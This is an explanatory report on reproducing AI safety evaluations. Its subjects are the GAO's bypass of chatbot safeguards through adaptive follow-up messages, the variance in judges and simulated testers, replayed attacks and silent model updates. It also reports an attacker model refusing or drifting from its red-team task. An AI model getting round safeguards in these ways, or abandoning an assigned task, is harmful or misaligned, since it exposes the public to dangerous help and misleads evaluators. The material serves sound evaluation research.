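The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. This took investigators less than 12 hours per product. Their messages first triggered each product's safeguards, which the investigators then got past. GAO checked with experts and through its own research that the information was feasible.

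These tests covered finished products with whatever filters and account checks each company had in place, which a test of the bare model leaves out. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had ended.

Brinsa also reports that the investigators began with prompts that other organizations had written in advance, and that these failed on all four products. The investigators succeeded after they started writing follow-up messages based on each product's answers. The same people therefore tried both fixed and responsive testing on the same products with the same goals. However, the follow-ups also gave them more attempts, so it is unclear how much of their success came from reading the replies and how much came from persistence.

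OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and, according to Brinsa, told GAO that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9 per cent per reply, yet GAO counted the exercise as a success for the attacker. The few bad replies may have contained most of the useful information, or the investigators may have assembled it from replies that were individually acceptable. Either way, a test that reports only the share of bad replies would have made ChatGPT look very safe.

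The tests don't measure how often real users obtain such information, and they can't be used to rank the companies. GAO tested two products on one scenario and two on another, and it did not publish which result belonged to which company. The companies have also changed their products since the spring.

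## How far results can be reproduced

Investigators who repeated GAO's tests today could get different results even if they did everything the same way, because the products have changed.

Researchers can try to reproduce a result in several ways. They can rerun the same test with the same tester and judge, which shows how much the score varies by chance. They can repeat it with another model as the tester to see whether the score depends on the choice of tester. Or they can design a new test of the same behaviour to see whether it supports the same conclusion.

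In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) reran one test and then changed its parts one at a time. They tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 six-turn conversations, with Grok 4.3 as the simulated user and GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| What the researchers changed | Conversations that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original run) | 82% |
| Asked the same judge again, five times | 81–83% |
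| Ran new conversations from the same briefs, three times | 82–87% |
| Had GPT-5.5 play the user | Above 90% |
| Had Opus 4.7 judge the original conversations | 80% |
| Had Grok 4.3 judge the original conversations | 95% |

Changing the simulated user or the judge could move the score by more than the margin of about 5 points that an evaluator would have estimated from only rerunning the test.

Evidence is mixed on whether evaluations with new designs reproduce earlier results. Sheahan and Carroll's rankings from ordinary chats almost exactly matched Petri's, but Desai and colleagues found that different refusal benchmarks often produced unrelated model rankings.

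### Where the variation comes from

A test might have given a different result with other scenarios, a tester who pressed harder, or a stricter judge. The target model might also have replied differently to the same message. The developer might have released a new version, or changed a filter or system prompt without telling anyone.

Suppose I testers each run S scenarios R times. If the effects of scenarios, testers and individual runs are independent, the variance of the average score is

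Variance = σ²(scenario) / S + σ²(tester) / I + σ²(run) / (S × I × R)

where each σ is the standard deviation from that source. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. If judges also vary, they add a term of their own, divided by the number of judges.

Suppose testers differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. With one tester, the middle term is 25, so the standard error is at least 5 points no matter how many scenarios the researchers add. With four testers, the middle term falls to 6.25 and the minimum standard error falls to 2.5 points.

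The formula can also help researchers decide how to spend a budget. The table assumes a budget of 400 conversations, and that scenarios and runs each have a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Scenarios | Testers | Runs of each scenario per tester | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 points |

A researcher who used the first design and calculated the standard error only from the spread between conversations would report 2.1 points, less than half the true figure.

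Comparisons between models can be more reliable than single scores. If a harsh tester lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. But the difference changes if the tester is harsher on one model than on the other, which the formula does not account for.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found signs of this when they tested open models on eight Norwegian safety scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target model's effect on the scores was 0.52, the tester's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. They concluded that the judges disagreed mostly about how strict to be, which largely cancels out when models are compared, but that the tester's effect does not cancel out. The strongest tester pushed the scores of all the safe models so low that the differences between them nearly disappeared, so the best tester for finding faults can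 be a poor one for ranking models.

They also measured how much repetition helps. For a safe model, a single run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The second figure understates the error because those nine runs were among the ten. Adding runs with the same tester also doesn't remove the tester's effect.

### Fixed prompts and changing answers

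The results of static tests also change, even though these tests have no tester to vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 settings, which combined five random seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random choices) with four sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

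Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received different labels under different settings. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8 per cent of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1.

Replies can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next piece of text. Small rounding differences on the chips can change which piece is most likely. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4 per cent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 per cent. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies in 9 of the 154 cases where all five of Qwen's replies were the same.

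Some of these changes are small, since moving from a refusal to partial help counts as a change. With only two labels, the average share of requests that changed fell from 24.9 per cent to 17.8 or 11.4 per cent, depending on whether partial help counted as harmful. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen's main measure counts a request as unstable if more than a fifth of its replies have a label other than the most common one, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm met that threshold.

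Changes to individual answers also tend to cancel out in an average. If 175 of the 876 requests were as unpredictable as a coin toss and the rest never changed, the overall score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points. A developer can therefore often compare two models' total scores using one reply per prompt, but needs several to find out which prompts a new version fails, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

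The judge can be a larger problem in a static test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Rewording the judges' instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

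Adding prompts does not reduce differences in how strict judges are overall, just as adding scenarios does not reduce differences between testers. Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Going further, to five versions and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

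The best way to reduce variance depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, about 80 per cent of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions helped most. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated the variance on two benchmarks for five models. Scenarios and judges contributed similar amounts for some models on one benchmark, but judges contributed at least six times as much as scenarios for every model on the other. Researchers can run a small trial with several judges to find the main source of variance before they spend the rest of the budget.

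### The same agent with different users

The effect of the choice of user simulator also varies from test to test. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average score of one GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user, a wider range than the gap of almost 9 points in *Lost in Simulation*. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) calls its results stable because the standard deviation across simulators was only 2.2 points on its main measure. But one agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, a gap large enough to reverse the order of two similar agents.

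Two simulators can also give the same score for different reasons. On the telephone-support tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but the benchmark's separate rating of the simulators was 0.474 for Sonnet and 0.737 for GPT-4.1-mini. The simulators' most common fault was revealing information too early, which sometimes raised the agent's score and sometimes lowered it. Agreement between two testers is therefore weak evidence that either behaves like a real user.

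### A pilot with 15 hostile conversations

Red-teaming agents can vary in a way that scripts cannot, because they may stop attacking. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues) reports a 2026 pilot study in which a specially trained attacker pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker held one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal with each model, making 15 conversations in total. The same three models judged every reply on a scale from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

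The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, two with Claude and one with each of the other models. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Two successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 77 per cent. Nobody repeated a conversation, so the study can't show how much the results vary by chance. *ADVERSA* (2026), a longer account of the work, warns against treating any of its findings as a stable property of the models.

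Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41 to 60 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft, and all three judges agreed on all four successes. The low agreement is therefore a serious problem for tracking small changes from round to round, but not for counting clear successes.

In earlier trials of 30 rounds, the attacker drifted from its goal. By rounds 20 to 30 it was copying the target's friendly tone and thanking it for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues attribute this to training the attacker only on single messages. They shortened the conversations and told the attacker to keep to its goal, which reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Three times, always in conversations with Gemini, the attacker refused to attack, so Gemini faced fewer real attacks than the other two targets.

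An attacker that stops attacking makes the target look safer, and a researcher who reads only the final score won't notice. Long tests are especially prone to this problem. If the failure rate falls after round 20, the researcher has to check whether the attacker was still attacking before concluding that the target had become more careful.

### The same name for a different model

A researcher who repeats a test a few months later may unknowingly be testing a different system. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider keeps the model but changes its filters, default settings or infrastructure, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

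In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offer dated or numbered model versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the developers gives outsiders a way to confirm that they are using the model described in the safety report. Choosing a dated version, temperature 0 and a fixed seed reduces variation in results, but the developer can still change the filters around the model.

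*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often unannounced changes occur. The researchers queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave to the next piece of text. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. The providers did not confirm the changes, and a change in these probabilities doesn't necessarily affect safety. But a company that rents an open model from a hosting service can't assume that the model will stay the same.

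Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name stayed the same, but the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

To tell whether a change in score is due to chance, Kaplan recommends first testing the same model twice and measuring how far apart the results are. In Fogliato and colleagues' deception test, for example, repeated runs ranged from 82 to 87 per cent, so a later score of 85 would be no evidence of improvement.

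Settings that look unrelated to safety can also change the result. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, up to three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved much like a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A tester who repeated the experiment without knowing the reasoning setting could reach the opposite conclusion.

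### When attack success rates can be compared

Even if a test can be repeated accurately, its score may not be comparable with another test's. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which rules out comparing the success rate of a single attempt with that of the best of hundreds of attempts. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately, which depends on the prompts and the judge.

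Many attack methods fail the first condition because their designers compare them with a single plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 160 plain requests up to 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the gap is approximate, but repetition could account for most of that method's apparent effectiveness.

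The prompts can undermine the second condition. The earlier study reported success rates of over 80 per cent for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Another team could therefore reproduce the reported success rates and still learn little about safety.

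Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models even when the conversations are identical. Fogliato and colleagues ran their deception test on three models and had each model judge all the results. The table shows the percentage of conversations that met the standard.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
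| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. This could be favouritism, or each model may have learned to avoid the kinds of statement it rates as deceptive. The only consistent result across these two judges is that Grok came last. As a judge, Grok gave every model nearly full marks, so its scores were of little use for ranking.

Judges with similar totals can also disagree on individual conversations. The totals from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed by only two points on GPT-5.5's conversations, but the two judges gave opposite verdicts on 26 of the 120. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target model, which requires people to check a sample of replies from each model.

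A red-teaming transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions proves that the model can do so, even if the next hundred attempts fail. Developers can act on such a finding without knowing how often the failure occurs, but they can't use it to tell which of two models is safer.

### Better records and more testers

The easiest remedy is to publish more. Gautam and colleagues want researchers to report, for every comparison, the scenarios, marking scheme, number of turns, sampling settings and number of runs, the exact versions of the target, tester and judge, and how much the results varied. If researchers also publish the transcripts, others can apply a new judge without running new conversations. They can also count attempts and see whether an attacker gave up, but they can't tell from a transcript what a different tester would have said.

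Using several testers reduces the error that comes from any one tester's quirks. If the standard deviation between testers is 5 points, using two auditors, as Petri 2.0 does, would reduce the standard error from 5 points to 3.5. This assumes that their quirks are independent, which is less likely if the testers come from the same company or were trained on similar data.

Several testers also find more faults than one. Jain and colleagues counted the different inputs that succeeded against each target in their security scenarios. Three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best single attacker. They also had three times as many attempts, so running one attacker for longer would probably have produced some of the gain.

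Researchers can average results across testers to estimate how a model responds to a typical tester, but for a worst-case rate they need the results of the most successful one. A report on a study with five testers should therefore state whether it gives their average result or the most successful tester's.

### Simulators that follow fixed rules

Researchers can also make the tester less variable. *TurnFlow* divides the simulated user's work into three stages. A language model first reads the target's reply and records what the target asked, missed or got wrong. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact. Finally, a language model puts that move into words.

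A rule could have the sleepless nurse mention the wine whenever the target asks what else she has taken. The language model would choose only the wording, so she could not volunteer the wine early with one target and forget it with another.

The results seem to reproduce fairly well. When the researchers replaced the language model inside the simulator, no target's pass rate changed by more than 4 points on a set of 100 scenarios, compared with gaps of 9 points or more in some other tests. But the two best models on *TurnFlow* differ by only 0.8 points, so their order could still depend on the simulator.

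*TurnFlow* handles judging the same way. A language model picks out the relevant evidence in the final reply, and a program applies the pass mark. Verdicts agreed 92 to 96 per cent of the time when a different model picked out the evidence, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the deception test. The tasks differ, and exact rules are easier to write for a user's stated requirements than for deception or emotional dependence.

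Fixed rules make a simulator consistent, but they don't ensure that it is realistic. If the designers wrongly assume that people always answer a direct question, every version of the simulator will contain the same error. Annotators gave 40 of the conversations an average of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but no one compared the targets' pass rates with their pass rates with real users.

### Freezing a conversation

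Researchers can remove variation from the tester by saving its messages and sending the same ones to every model. This turns a responsive test into a static one that costs much less to run and that anyone with the messages can rerun.

Saved attack messages may work less well when replayed. When Jain and colleagues tested this, a third of the replays failed even against the model that the attack had originally beaten. Success on other models depended heavily on which model the attack was developed against. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays on Gemini, while attacks developed against Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4, so a fixed set made only from attacks on Gemini would make GPT-5.4 look almost immune.

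Ordinary conversations have the same problem. *TurnFlow* used scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model was given the user's messages from the successful conversation, it passed 45.8 per cent of the time, rising to 62.5 per cent when it also received the other model's replies. When the test was reversed, models that had passed now failed 54.2 per cent of the time with the user's messages alone and 60.4 per cent with the replies as well. When a model received messages or a history from its own earlier conversation, its result changed in at most 3.6 per cent of cases. Chance therefore explains little of the effect, and results from a fixed conversation partly reflect the model that helped to create it.

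A frozen tester also can't answer a new question or adapt to exploit a weakness that only the new model has. The set is still useful for checking whether an update has brought back a known fault, but finding new faults requires a live tester.

### What testers keep private

Full publication would make results easier to reproduce, but attackers could copy successful messages, developers could train on them, and transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or details of real people's lives. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues withheld the attack prompts but released their other materials, so outsiders can check the scoring but can't rerun the attacks.

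Researchers could publish the settings, verdicts and harmless parts of the transcripts, and let vetted outsiders rerun the full test. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private items, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An outsider with access to the items could then confirm that two models faced the same test, while the items stay hidden from everyone else. Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Replicate, already identifies model versions by hash, so a tester can check that a model has not changed.

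Getting access to the models can be as hard as getting access to the tests. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and in the public interest, if those researchers disclose their methods and notify the developer.
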